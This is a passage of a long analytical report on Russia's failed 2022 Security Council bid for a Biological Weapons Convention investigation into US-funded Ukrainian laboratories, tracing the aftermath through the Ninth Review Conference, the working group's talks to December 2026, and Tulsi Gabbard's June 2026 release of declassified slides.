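- All 15 members of the Council would form a commission to investigate Russia's claims.
- The Secretary-General and the convention's small support unit in Geneva would assist it.
- The commission would report to the Council, with recommendations, by 30 November.
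- It would also inform the convention's review conference, which was due to open on 28 November.

The draft contained very little else. Quinn (2022) noted in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* that it did not explain how the commission or the investigation would work. It named no chair and did not specify how members would gather evidence beyond what Russia had supplied. The commission would have included Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the two accused countries, but not Ukraine, the other.

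It was also unclear whether anyone would visit a laboratory. Nebenzia told the Council on 27 October that the draft was aimed at setting up and "dispatching" a commission, but Zanders, in The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, found no hint of visits in the letter or the draft. Investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter any part of its territory, including the parts that Russian troops held. Zanders compares this to Halabja, a Kurdish city in Iraq that the Iraqi government attacked with chemical weapons in March 1988. UN investigators could not go there, even though Iran controlled much of the surrounding region. Samples from a Ukrainian laboratory that Russia, the accuser, had occupied would also have been poor evidence.

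Ukraine's delegate told the Council on 27 October that her country was ready to receive independent international experts at its public health facilities. Russia did not change its draft to take up the offer.

### What the UN knew

At the same meeting Adedeji Ebo, the deputy head of the UN's disarmament office, repeated the office's statement from the spring that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. This time he also discussed Article VI. According to the United Nations summary, he said that the convention does not specify what kind of investigation the Council may start, and that its members had never agreed on any procedures. He said his office was ready to support an investigation if the Council ordered one.

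American and French diplomats treated the UN's lack of knowledge as evidence for their side. Nebenzia asked whether they thought Russia was naive enough to believe that the United States would tell the UN about secret programmes. His retort was fair, since an office that cannot inspect laboratories would probably not know about a hidden programme. But it was not evidence that such a programme existed, and Russia had the burden of showing that one did.

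### Negotiations without changes

Russia held two rounds of talks on the draft, on 26 and 31 October, and on 1 November put it forward for a vote without changes. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, reports that many members did not engage with the text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States apparently used the talks to accuse Russia of spreading disinformation.

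Some other members suggested that the text set out the commission's exact mandate, structure and methods, because this would be the first investigation under Article VI and later ones might copy it. Russia did not add these details. Zanders suspects that it had no time, because negotiating them would have made the 30 November deadline impossible to meet.

Dmitry Polyanskiy, Nebenzia's deputy, complained before the vote that Western countries had "essentially derailed the negotiations". They had shown little interest in improving the draft, but Russia had also ignored the members who did want to improve the text, and it needed their votes.

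### The vote of 2 November

The Council voted late in the afternoon of 2 November, by a show of hands:

| Vote | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | 2 | China, Russia |
| Against | 3 | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining | 10 | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

The draft resolution received two votes in favour and needed at least nine. The three votes against came from permanent members but did not count as vetoes, because the draft would have failed even if all three had abstained. Security Council Report had thought the three would probably abstain, but noted that they might vote against the draft to underline their objection.

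Zanders explains the lack of a veto differently. He argues that the Council must have treated this vote as procedural, because the UN Charter gives permanent members no veto over procedural questions. His evidence is that the president, Ghana's ambassador, announced that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes" and did not mention a negative vote by a permanent member. But two votes are too few to pass any resolution, so the announcement is equally consistent with a substantive vote. Lawyers today generally regard a decision to open an investigation as substantive. This could matter a great deal to a future accuser with nine votes, because on Zanders's view a permanent member could not block the inquiry.

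### Why ten members abstained

All the abstaining members except Gabon explained themselves after the vote. Their reasons, as the UN Security Council recorded them, differed more than the count suggests:

| Member | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| Albania | Russia's claims were unsubstantiated |
| Brazil | The conditions for an investigation had not been met "at the moment" |
| Gabon | Gave none |
| Ghana | An investigation requires a compelling case at first sight, and Geneva had ended without consensus |
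| India | Members should settle such matters through consultation and cooperation |
| Ireland | Russia had presented no substantive or credible evidence |
| Kenya | All parties must have confidence in the investigators |
| Mexico | The evidence, the deadline and the commission's membership were all inadequate |
| Norway | The complaint was in bad faith and would set a bad precedent |
| United Arab Emirates | Members did not broadly agree on when and how to use Article VI |

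Mexico's explanation was the most useful because its delegate, Juan Gómez Robledo Verduzco, separated the right to complain from the merits of this complaint. He did not object to the Council taking up a case under Article VI, and said the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss one. But he thought an accuser must first provide credible evidence, and that Russia had not provided any in the debate or the talks.

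He then argued that nobody could set up the commission, give it a mandate, carry out an investigation and write a report within 28 days. He also said that no state should be "judge and jury" in an inquiry that claims to be independent, so Russia, as a party to the war, should have no seat on the commission. By the same reasoning the United States should not have had a seat either, though he did not mention this. He contrasted the draft with the Council's 1999 resolution on Iraq, which set out the tasks of a new inspection body in great detail.

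Norway's delegate said the annexes consisted mostly of Russia's assertions, interpretations and conclusions. She thought the underlying papers pointed to peaceful cooperation. She said Norway abstained to protect future requests made in good faith. She also objected that the state making the complaint had drafted the resolution about it. A country without a seat on the Council would have needed a member to bring such a text to a vote.

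Abstaining had the same effect on the result as voting against. It let Ireland and Norway reject the charge without seeming to oppose investigations in general, and it let India and the United Arab Emirates avoid judging the charge at all. Zanders thinks the ten deliberately adopted a common strategy, because the draft was bound to fail if none of them voted for it. Albania's delegate welcomed their unity, but the record does not show that they had agreed beforehand to abstain.

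Nine members rejected the evidence in their speeches: France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Albania, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and, in more careful language, Brazil and Ghana. Lentzos concludes from the vote and the explanations that 13 members considered the allegations to lack evidence. Of the other four, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates gave other reasons, and Gabon had called on 27 October for a "transparent, impartial and independent inquiry". Gabon may have abstained because it did not think Russia's commission would be such an inquiry.

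The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that no one was "buying it except China". China's delegate expressed grave concern about "suspected" American activities and called Russia's request reasonable and legitimate, but he did not say that anyone had broken the treaty. Zanders suggests that China had a further motive for backing the request, because if later investigations had followed the Russian model, China would always have had a seat on the commission, even when China was the accused.

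### Whether the Council must act, and on what evidence

Polyanskiy argued after the vote that Western countries had shown they had no intention of keeping their obligations under Article VI. He quoted the clause in which every member undertakes to cooperate with any investigation that the Council "may initiate". But that duty begins only once the Council has started an investigation, so a member that votes against starting one is not refusing to cooperate. The word "may" leaves the Council to decide whether to investigate, as does the article of the UN Charter that lets it investigate disputes.

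Russia could more plausibly have argued that the Council must give a complaint proper consideration. The Council debated this complaint on 27 October, but Zanders points out that Nebenzia had asked for a meeting to consider the draft resolution, whereas Article VI provides for a request to consider the complaint itself. The members voted down a proposal for a commission and did not rule on whether Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty.

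Article VI says a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", but members have never agreed on what this standard means. Taken literally, it would require the accuser to prove the case before anyone investigates it, which would make the investigation pointless. But if any documents at all were enough, a government could have a rival investigated whenever it liked.

The abstaining members looked for a standard in between. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning one strong enough to need an answer, and Norway used the phrase "probable cause", from criminal law. Both tests are sensible, and Russia's case did badly on both because its papers showed that Ukraine had dangerous germs and American money but did not show a hostile purpose.

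The Trench proposes a stricter rule, under which a state could not support an Article VI complaint with evidence that another formal body had already found inconclusive or insufficient. This would have stopped Russia from taking the evidence it had presented in Geneva to the Security Council. Lentzos notes that nothing currently prevents Russia from submitting further requests of the same kind.

The rule could also block a true charge, because "inconclusive" may only mean that the accused country denied everything. An accuser with satellite pictures and a few witnesses may have nothing new to add a month later, because the missing evidence is at a site the accused country controls. The rule would do less harm if it excluded only evidence that technical experts had examined and found to be forged or misread.

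Zanders stresses that Russia obtained many of the papers it used as evidence by invading Ukraine, a grave breach of the UN Charter. This is a good reason to check carefully whether the papers are complete and genuine, but it does not make a genuine document false. Most of the objections in Geneva concerned what the papers meant.

### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter might have kept both Russia and the United States out of the vote. It requires that in decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The rule was a compromise from 1945. The Americans and the British thought that no country should judge its own case, while the Soviet Union wanted no limits on the veto. They agreed that a party must abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement but may vote on coercive measures under Chapter VII,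 such as sanctions.

To apply the rule to Russia's draft, one has to show three things:

1. **The decision fell under Chapter VI.** It probably did. That chapter expressly allows the Council to investigate disputes, and Russia's text contained none of the usual language of Chapter VII.
2. **There was a dispute.** Russia said that two countries had broken a treaty, and both denied it.
3. **A voting member was a party to it.** Russia was the accuser and the United States one of the accused. Ukraine was the other, but it had no vote.

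On this reading, both Russia and the United States should have abstained. Neither did, and nobody at the meeting objected, including Norway, which had said in February that Russia should have abstained when it vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine.

Council members followed the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960. In 1960, for example, Argentina abstained on a resolution criticising Israel for abducting the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Since then the Council has mostly ignored the rule. Governments still complain about this often enough that the rule has probably not lapsed in law, but it is very hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice has held that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and who the parties are. A permanent member could insist that this preliminary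 question is substantive, and veto it.

The United States could have abstained voluntarily and challenged Russia to do the same. The draft was going to fail anyway, so abstaining would not have changed the result, but the United States might then have had to abstain in later disputes where its veto mattered.

The arithmetic shows how little the rule would have changed in November 2022, and when it could make a difference:

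| Case | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 2 | 3 | 10 | Fails, seven votes short |
| Russia and the United States abstain | 1 | 2 | 12 | Fails, eight votes short |
| They abstain, and all ten elected members vote for | 11 | 2 | 2 | Fails, because France and the United Kingdom veto it |
| As above, but France and the United Kingdom also abstain | 11 | 0 | 4 | Passes |

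Russia would have lost its own vote, leaving only China's in support. Even if it had won over every elected member, it would still have needed France and the United Kingdom not to use their vetoes. The rule would have left those vetoes intact, because Russia had not accused either country in its complaint and so neither was a party to the dispute in the ordinary sense.

The rule would have decided the outcome only in the last case, by preventing the United States from vetoing an inquiry that no other permanent member opposed. It would not have helped Russia much after that, because the United States could still have vetoed sanctions under Chapter VII if the commission had found a violation.

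### Whether the procedure worked

France's ambassador said after the vote that Russia's lies "deceive no one". On this view, Article VI had worked as intended, because Russia made a weak charge and the Council declined to pursue it. The members had heard the allegations several times since March, and most had also attended the Geneva meeting, where experts had reviewed the evidence. A threshold that stops weak charges protects innocent countries. Without one, an accuser could repeatedly have inspectors sent to a rival's laboratories, and every inquiry would suggest to the public that there was something to find.

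The votes also support this view. The Western permanent members could have vetoed the draft, so an elected member could have voted for it as a favour to Russia with little risk of creating the commission, but none did. Brazil, Gabon and India had all declined in September to condemn Russia's referendums in occupied Ukraine, so loyalty to Washington is unlikely to explain their abstentions on this draft. If ten members had backed the draft, Russia could more easily have blamed its failure on the American veto.

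But the Council reached its decision without any technical inquiry. Diplomats judged the papers using whatever advice their own governments gave them, and nobody from the UN inspected a laboratory or interviewed a scientist in Odesa. Ghana's ambassador said that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle the question of Ukraine's biological programmes. No such institution existed, which is why Brazil, India and Mexico asked in their speeches for a way to verify compliance.

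The Western members hinted that an inquiry would be useless because Russia would reject any finding it disliked. Russia very likely would have, but Ghana, Brazil and other undecided governments might have accepted a sound report. A small group of independent experts could have taken up Ukraine's offer and started with the Odesa institute, which Ukraine controlled and whose poor records were among the more awkward facts in the case. They could have counted the strains there and tried to find out what they were used for.

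A true charge is a better test of the procedure. If the United States had taken its correct suspicion about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to the Council in 1980, several members might still have decided, as Mexico did in 2022, that the evidence was not yet credible enough. Even if nine members had voted for an inquiry, the Soviet Union could have vetoed it and prevented the kind of on-site work that eventually settled the matter.

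The Council was right to reject this draft, but its decision gives little reason for confidence in Article VI. A complaint against a permanent member can fail because it is false, because the accuser cannot obtain the proof, or because the accused vetoes it, and the result would look much the same in each case. In 2022 the explanations of vote showed that the evidence was the main problem, but they are the opinions of governments and do not clear anyone of the allegations. TASS reported that Polyanskiy told the Council Russia still had its questions, whatever the result.

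Russia had known about the gaps in the procedure for months. At a meeting in April 2022, it had proposed a group of experts to work out how Article VI should operate. BWPP's *Article VI to Article XI of the article-by-article review* (2022), a report on that meeting, records the objection that this would put the Security Council, with its vetoes, at the centre of every decision to investigate. Russia repeated the proposal on 7 November, five days after losing the vote. The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (2022) states that members had never adopted specific procedures for starting or conducting these investigations. The group would have met for two weeks a year until 2026 and worked by consensus, so any government in it could have blocked rules that others might later use to investigate it.

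## The charge after its defeat, November 2022 to December 2026

Russia fell seven votes short in the Security Council on 2 November 2022. On 28 November, the members of the convention met in Geneva for their Ninth Review Conference. The conference worked by consensus, so any one country could block a text, and Russia needed no other country's support to do so.

### The Ninth Review Conference

Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, report that Russia wanted the conference's final document to call for further investigation of its allegations and record Russia's dissatisfaction with the American and Ukrainian answers. It also wanted the group of experts on Article VI that it had proposed in November. According to BWPP (2022), Russia invited delegates to a breakfast briefing one Monday on the outcome of the September consultations.

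Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, wrote in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that nobody beyond Russia's closest political allies supported the substance of the charge. Countries usually coordinate in regional groups at UN meetings, but Russia announced at the review conference that it would form a group with itself as the only member.

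A review conference normally produces a document in three parts: an account of the proceedings, a declaration that goes through the treaty article by article, and decisions about future work. By 15 December the draft declaration was 14 pages long. Around noon on 16 December, the last day of the conference, the president, Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, asked whether everyone could accept it. Guthrie's *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) describes many minutes of silence as delegations waited to see who would object first. Then Russia said it could not agree. After more talks Bencini dropped the whole declaration, and early that evening the conference adopted the rest of the document.

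Members use these declarations to record how they understand the treaty. In 1996, for example, they declared that any hostile use of biological agents breaches Article I. The older understandings still stand, but members added none in 2022, when a country first used Article VI and members found that they had agreed on little about it. A government that wants to bring a complaint still has no agreed standard of evidence to meet.

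The Ukrainian laboratories were only one reason for this failure. Mackby and Katakam list Russia's wording among several contentious issues, some of them unrelated to the war. Iran had long opposed a scientific advisory body, and some governments insisted on deleting every reference to COVID-19. Konstantin Vorontsov, who spoke for Russia, blamed one unnamed country, presumably the United States, for blocking the declaration. He was right in the narrow sense that either side could have ended the quarrel over Russia's wording by giving way. But Russia would only have had to drop a few sentences about a charge it could repeat elsewhere, while the others would have had to endorse the idea that the charge was still open.

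After Vorontsov's speech, the American delegate, Kenneth Ward, said President Putin's government was "driven by lies, hatred, and warmongering", and his delegation walked out.

The dispute over Ukraine prevented members from agreeing on their declaration, but they did agree to reopen the subject of verification, 21 years after the United States ended the talks on a verification protocol in 2001. The United States had proposed in late 2021 that members look again at compliance, and had accepted the idea of a body to promote peaceful cooperation, which it used to oppose. The conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with permission to consider legally binding measures, and gave the treaty's support unit a fourth employee.

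### What the working group has proposed

The working group also decides by consensus. It had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026. The review conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but when its December 2025 session closed, delegates had just reached page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft report, according to CBW Events. They arranged an extra session for February 2026.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated that October, makes several recommendations that would fill gaps exposed by the Ukrainian case. Governments would include their international assistance programmes in their annual confidence-building reports. The American reports had left such programmes out, as Russia complained. Members would also review the reporting forms every five years, and an online collection would gather lessons from voluntary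 transparency measures, which would include visits such as the one Georgia hosted in 2018. The draft acknowledges, as Georgia and Germany did after that visit, that such measures cannot replace verification.

These changes are useful, though they would hardly have stopped Russia in 2022. Most of the facts about the Ukrainian laboratories were already public, and Russia's case depended on how it interpreted them. A fuller American report would mainly have helped other governments. They could have found the projects in one place and seen that the United States had declared them before anyone complained.

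Russia has tried to turn its grievance into a permanent reporting duty by proposing that the annual reports also cover military laboratories abroad. At the August 2026 session, it pressed for wording that would keep such earlier proposals under consideration. The idea has some merit whatever Russia's motives, because a declared laboratory is harder to portray as secret. Delegates settled the passage about annual reports on the last afternoon, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time.

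The group has been more modest on compliance and verification. As of August, the main proposal was to create another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might involve. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates argued about which subjects the new group could take up and whether anything it produced could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. On the last day, the Dutch diplomat who was mediating offered a compromise that borrowed language from Article I, and the delegates accepted nearly all of the remaining text.

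Governments had by then agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the whole report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreement is provisional, and if the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. The remaining text also included some of the hardest questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the old dispute over export controls, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

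Another open question was how far the new bodies would have to work by consensus. If a future verification group needs consensus to reach a conclusion about an accusation, the accuser and the accused can each block it, as happened at the consultative meeting in September 2022.

Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But the Americans were also in a minority on several points at the session. For instance, they alone opposed money from donors outside the treaty, such as the European Union, and Guthrie thought this might reflect a change in US policy.

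Bencini warned the delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether to work on the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so stronger rules for investigating alleged use could fit there. Such rules would not help with a charge like Russia's, which is mainly about developing weapons.

The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was scheduled by UNODA to end on 11 December. The members still had no agreed report when it opened. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the delegates in a video address to agree on one that week so that it could go to the next review conference in 2027. An accuser who asked for a consultative meeting on the opening morning would have used the same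 procedure as Russia did in 2022.

Even success in December would not bring inspectors soon, because the review conference would first have to approve the new verification group, and the group would then have to negotiate. Meyer had warned in August that some decisions might have to take effect at the 2027 conference itself, or they could wait until the next one in 2032.

### The briefings go on, and the American programme shrinks

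While the diplomats negotiated, Russia's defence ministry continued its briefings. During 2023 and 2024 General Igor Kirillov, who had made the accusation about deaths at the Lugar Center, claimed that the Pentagon was moving unfinished work from Ukraine to other regions, including Central Asia and Africa. A bomb killed him in Moscow in December 2024, and Alexei Rtishchev took over his command and continued to brief on the same subject. The accusations had spread to NATO by May 2026, when the head of the FSB, Alexander Bortnikov, said it was continuing a programme to create biological weapons, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

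Moving the charge to new places helps the accuser. The British experts could explain in Geneva why an institute in Odesa might keep 422 strains of cholera, but their explanation does not answer a claim about a clinic in Africa. The laboratories there would need their own defenders, who would have to start over.

Meanwhile, the American government was considering whether to keep paying for such laboratories. In March 2025 the Pentagon told its agencies for biological and chemical defence to work out what would happen if they lost a quarter or more of their staff and money, or closed completely. Regan (2025), in *Ceding American Biodefense Is a Gift to Russia*, considered this very different from an ordinary budget exercise and feared it would end Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme that had helped the Ukrainian laboratories. When he wrote, the Pentagon had requested the cuts only as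 options and had not yet ordered them. It is unclear how much of the programme's laboratory work has survived since then.

Regan also described how Russia took advantage when the United States ended aid partnerships in Africa during an Ebola outbreak, sending officials to Uganda to help fight the disease. Such help gives Russia some credibility when it accuses the Americans of spreading disease.

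Closing the programme would not refute the charge, because Russia can say that the weapons work took place before the closure or has moved. It would probably make the charge harder to answer, because the people who ran the projects know what each laboratory bought and why. Once they have left, there may be no one who can answer a new question about an old freezer. Public explanations can also disappear. In April 2020 the State Department published a plain account of what the Pentagon's programme did in Ukraine, but by June 2026 that page was no longer available, according to Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026).

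### Gabbard's release of 12 June 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic member of Congress, had taken an interest in the laboratories since the first weeks of the war. In a video released on 13 March 2022, she said there were "25 to 30 U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine" that worked on dangerous pathogens. She called for a ceasefire around them until they were secured and the pathogens destroyed. She did not say that the laboratories were making weapons, but the American magazine Reason notes that she hinted at gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more infectious or more harmful. Senator Mitt Romney accused her of "treasonous lies", and Russian state television called her a friend.

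President Trump later made her director of national intelligence, the official who oversees the American intelligence agencies. In late May 2026 she announced that she would leave, citing her husband's serious illness. On 12 June, with less than three weeks left in the post, she raised the subject of the laboratories again.

Her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced that months of searching through intelligence files had produced new evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) makes these further claims:

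- Many of the laboratories have worked with hazardous and highly contagious pathogens, in some cases on dangerous gain-of-function research, with very little oversight.
- "Powerful people" deliberately covered up the laboratories' existence, locations and funding, and called anyone who mentioned them a foreign asset or a traitor.
- Officials of the Biden administration, and health professionals such as Anthony Fauci, who had been the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, lied about the laboratories.
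- War could compromise the Ukrainian laboratories. The intelligence agencies had warned earlier that Russia might attack, seize or damage one of them.
- Gabbard had ordered the agencies to collect more intelligence on such laboratories abroad, and they were already learning about clinical trials that raised ethical and security concerns.

The release presents the laboratories as a danger to health and a waste of American money. It does not allege that any of them developed biological weapons.

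### What the four slides contain

The declassified evidence consisted of four slides, partly redacted. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the biodefence programme at George Mason University, describes them as a draft memo with comments still in the margins, a badly inaccurate map, and two slides of charts and figures.

Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* describes what seems to be the same memo, an assessment of a veterinary laboratory in Kharkiv. The laboratory had received Pentagon money and held hundreds of samples of dangerous pathogens, including the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease people catch from livestock. The analysts warned that the war could damage the laboratory or put it in Russian hands, and that Russian propaganda could target it.

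Laura Loomer, a conservative activist who published her own review of the slides, said that the map of Ukraine was AI-generated and got the geography wrong. The charts draw on American budget figures and on the work of Black & Veatch, an American engineering firm that built and improved laboratories for the Pentagon. According to Fox News, individual projects cost about $1.7 million to $3.5 million. One slide presents a "web of connections" among Ukrainian laboratories, American agencies, universities and contractors.

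Fox News also found a statement that more than 40 Ukrainian laboratories had received American funding, and a list of pathogens that the network had studied or stored, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and Marburg virus. The Pentagon had already given a total of 46 sites in March 2022. The list is alarming but hard to interpret, because it combines studying with storing, and studying a pathogen can mean either growing it live in a high-security laboratory or learning to recognise it with a test kit.

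The slides do not support the most important claims in the press release. Raymond, who checked them for an Irish news site, found no mention of 120 laboratories in 30 countries or of gain-of-function research. He also wrote that they do not mention American funding, which is probably wrong or too sweeping, given the other descriptions. Fox News reports what American taxpayers spent on particular buildings, and the press release refers to American funding in its first sentence. Raymond's other two points fit what everyone else found.

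| Claim in the press release | What the slides offer |
|---|---|
| The United States funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries | Details about Ukraine only |
| Some laboratories did dangerous gain-of-function research | No mention of it |
| War put Ukrainian laboratories at risk | A draft memo about one laboratory in Kharkiv supports this |
| Officials covered up the laboratories | No document in which an official hides or denies one |

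The Pandora Report adds that none of the material came from a finished intelligence product, a report that analysts have completed and their agency has approved. A draft can still be accurate, but the ODNI logo on each slide gave the impression that the agencies stood behind everything on it.

### Where the material came from

Loomer found that several of the graphics closely resembled material that Russia had already published, with the ODNI logo added. The Pandora Report agrees with her about the last two slides and traces them to a Russian briefing. Loomer is not a specialist in biological weapons, and Gregory Koblentz, who leads the programme that publishes the Pandora Report, had already written in defence of Ukraine's record. But they come from very different political camps, and anyone can test their claim by comparing the slides with the Russian originals.

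The Russian origin does not make the contents false. Black & Veatch worked for the Pentagon in Ukraine, and some of the papers that Russia circulated at the United Nations were probably genuine. The problem is that an American agency appeared to confirm the Russian account independently when it was partly repeating it. The KGB's story about AIDS had gained false confirmation in much the same way, through an Indian newspaper. But in 2026 the borrowed material came through the accused government's own intelligence office, which made it look much more authoritative.

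No public evidence shows that Gabbard knew where the slides came from. Her staff may have found the charts in an American file where someone had saved them as an example of Russian propaganda, or may have taken them from the internet. Either mistake would be serious for an intelligence service, whose work is largely finding out where information comes from.

### The case for Gabbard and the replies to her

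Gabbard's supporters argue that officials dismissed legitimate questions about the laboratories as Russian propaganda. The events of 2022 partly support this. Her statement that the United States funded at least 25 laboratories in Ukraine was correct, and if anything too low. The fear that fighting might release germs was reasonable, and the World Health Organization shared it. The American ambassador's denial in the Security Council was so broad that a viewer who knew the United States was paying for dozens of laboratories could easily have thought the ambassador was lying.

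There were also fair questions about oversight, given the Odesa institute's poor records and the gap in the American annual reports. An American taxpayer who believed none of Russia's claims might still want to know who checked what foreign laboratories did with the money, and whether any of it went to gain-of-function research. Calling such questions treason was unfair and unwise, because it suggested there was no good answer.

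The accusation of a cover-up is much weaker. When Gabbard posted her video in March 2022, the Pentagon had published the number of sites and the total cost two days earlier, and the State Department's explanation had been online for almost two years. American officials had explained the programme badly, but they had not kept it secret. The Kharkiv memo even supports the case of the officials Gabbard accused, because it shows that intelligence analysts expected false claims about the laboratory and had reason to be wary when they appeared.

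Her other claims are unproven. The press release names no laboratory that did gain-of-function research, and no clinical trial, sponsor or patient. Clinical trials at foreign laboratories are often ordinary, so the claim about them means little without details. If the agencies have since found a badly run trial, that would be worth knowing, but it would not show that anyone was developing a weapon.

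Specialists were scathing about the release. The Pandora Report called the affair a "biolab snipe hunt", American slang for searching for something that does not exist. Al Mauroni, a former biodefence official at the Pentagon, called the release a "nothing burger". Loomer, usually a fierce supporter of the president, wrote that there was no evidence of biological weapons research in Ukraine's programme with the United States. Christopher Miller of the *Financial Times* thought Gabbard had twisted the facts on purpose, but the evidence does not show that she did so deliberately.

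Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected the allegations as baseless and said the cooperation had served public health, disease surveillance and laboratory safety. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukraine also said the 2022 consultations had found no evidence of biological weapons activity. But the Geneva meeting made no finding, although most of the governments that gave a view there rejected the charge. Ukraine would have done better to cite those governments' statements, especially the British experts' point-by-point reply.

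### How Russia used the release

Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, quickly endorsed the release, calling it "exactly what" she and the defence ministry had been saying. A network of fake accounts known as Matryoshka put out at least six false videos about it in one day, according to Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks such campaigns. LetsData, a technology company with Ukrainian founders, found that pro-Kremlin channels presented the release as official confirmation and Gabbard as a whistleblower fighting a "deep state".

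The defence ministry held its own briefing a week later. Further statements followed into the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Official | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Alexei Rtishchev, head of the chemical and biological defence troops | New wartime documents pointed to military research in Ukraine and proved a breach of the convention |
| By 24 September | Alexei Shevtsov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Washington had found the courage to admit its military biological work |
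| 24 September | Sergey Ryabkov, deputy foreign minister | Russia had received no official answers from Ukraine or the United States |
| 20 October | Konstantin Vorontsov, foreign ministry arms control official | Gabbard's admission confirmed that Russia's complaints were justified |

Rtishchev said he had new documents, but much of his argument rested on the 2005 agreement and the stocks of cholera, tularaemia and brucellosis, all of which Russia had raised in Geneva four years earlier. He also said that the laboratories had done some of the research in secret and had given their Ukrainian staff only limited access to it. Secret research would be more serious than the size of a germ collection, if the documents supported the claim, but limited access alone does not show what anyone was working on.

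Shevtsov's statement, which the Russian state broadcaster RT reported, apparently refers to Gabbard's release but changes its meaning. She had described American funding for laboratories that worked on dangerous germs, not military research or an American admission of it. Shevtsov's statement also seems to contradict Ryabkov's, because an American admission of military biological work would have given Russia the answer that Ryabkov said it was still waiting for. Russian officials could nevertheless use whichever version suited the occasion.

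Vorontsov spoke in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to RIA Novosti, he said that an analysis of the Ukrainian projects led to the conclusion that someone had been developing, or was still developing, components of biological weapons close to Russia's border. He then said that Gabbard had acknowledged that Washington spent years financing "potentially risky" experiments with viruses in more than 120 foreign laboratories, over 40 of them in Ukraine.

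Vorontsov's version is closer to Gabbard's press release than Shevtsov's, but it also goes beyond what the release says. The release refers to research on hazardous pathogens at many of the laboratories and gain-of-function research in some cases, while Vorontsov attributed risky virus experiments to all 120. More importantly, he used a statement about funding to support a conclusion about weapons. Nobody at the 2022 consultative meeting had disputed that the United States paid for the laboratories. The argument there was about the purpose of the work. Gabbard's release contains no evidence on that question, so it could not strengthen Russia's case on its weakest point.

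It did make the case sound stronger. A delegate in New York who hears that the former head of American intelligence has confirmed the story would have to look up the press release, and then the four slides, to learn that she confirmed something else, and most listeners will not do this.

### A defence that depended on who was in office

In October 2026 Russia was still pressing the charge at the United Nations, almost four years after the Security Council turned it down and about thirteen years after the first online article about the laboratory planned for Merefa. That is not especially long for such an accusation. China and North Korea have still not withdrawn their 1952 accusation. No body under the BWC has the power to declare a charge false, so the accuser decides when it ends, and Russia loses very little by repeating this one.

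The release of June 2026 exposed a weakness in the American defence that few people had considered in 2022. Much of that defence rested on statements by diplomats and spokesmen, which a later government can contradict for reasons of its own. Gabbard's main targets were her domestic opponents, and she was continuing an argument that had started with the reaction to her own video. But the Russian foreign ministry can quote her attack on them as easily as a statement about Ukraine. By the summer of 2026, the American government was denouncing the laboratories while still denying that it had run weapons programmes there.

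Other parts of the defence do not depend on who is president of the United States. The text of the 2005 agreement, the Turkish manufacturer's letter and the British figures on anthrax in Ukraine are as strong or as weak as they were in September 2022. An accused country that expects elections would benefit from publishing its evidence early, and preferably also giving it to other governments, so that its own later officials cannot remove it.

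The release would also make it harder to apply the rule that The Trench proposed after the 2022 vote, which would bar an accuser from bringing a complaint to the Security Council with evidence that another formal body had already found insufficient. Russia could present the slides as new American evidence from 2026, even though at least two of them seem to repeat Russian material. To apply the rule properly, someone would have to trace each document to its source, and the convention doesn't assign that job to anyone.

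A new government may also tell the truth about an old one, as Boris Yeltsin did about Sverdlovsk in 1992. He too had political reasons to discredit his predecessors, but scientists could go to the city and check his account. Gabbard's release gave outsiders four slides to check, in which they found a memo about a veterinary laboratory and some charts from a Russian briefing.

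## AI-biology research as material for accusations, 2024 to 2026

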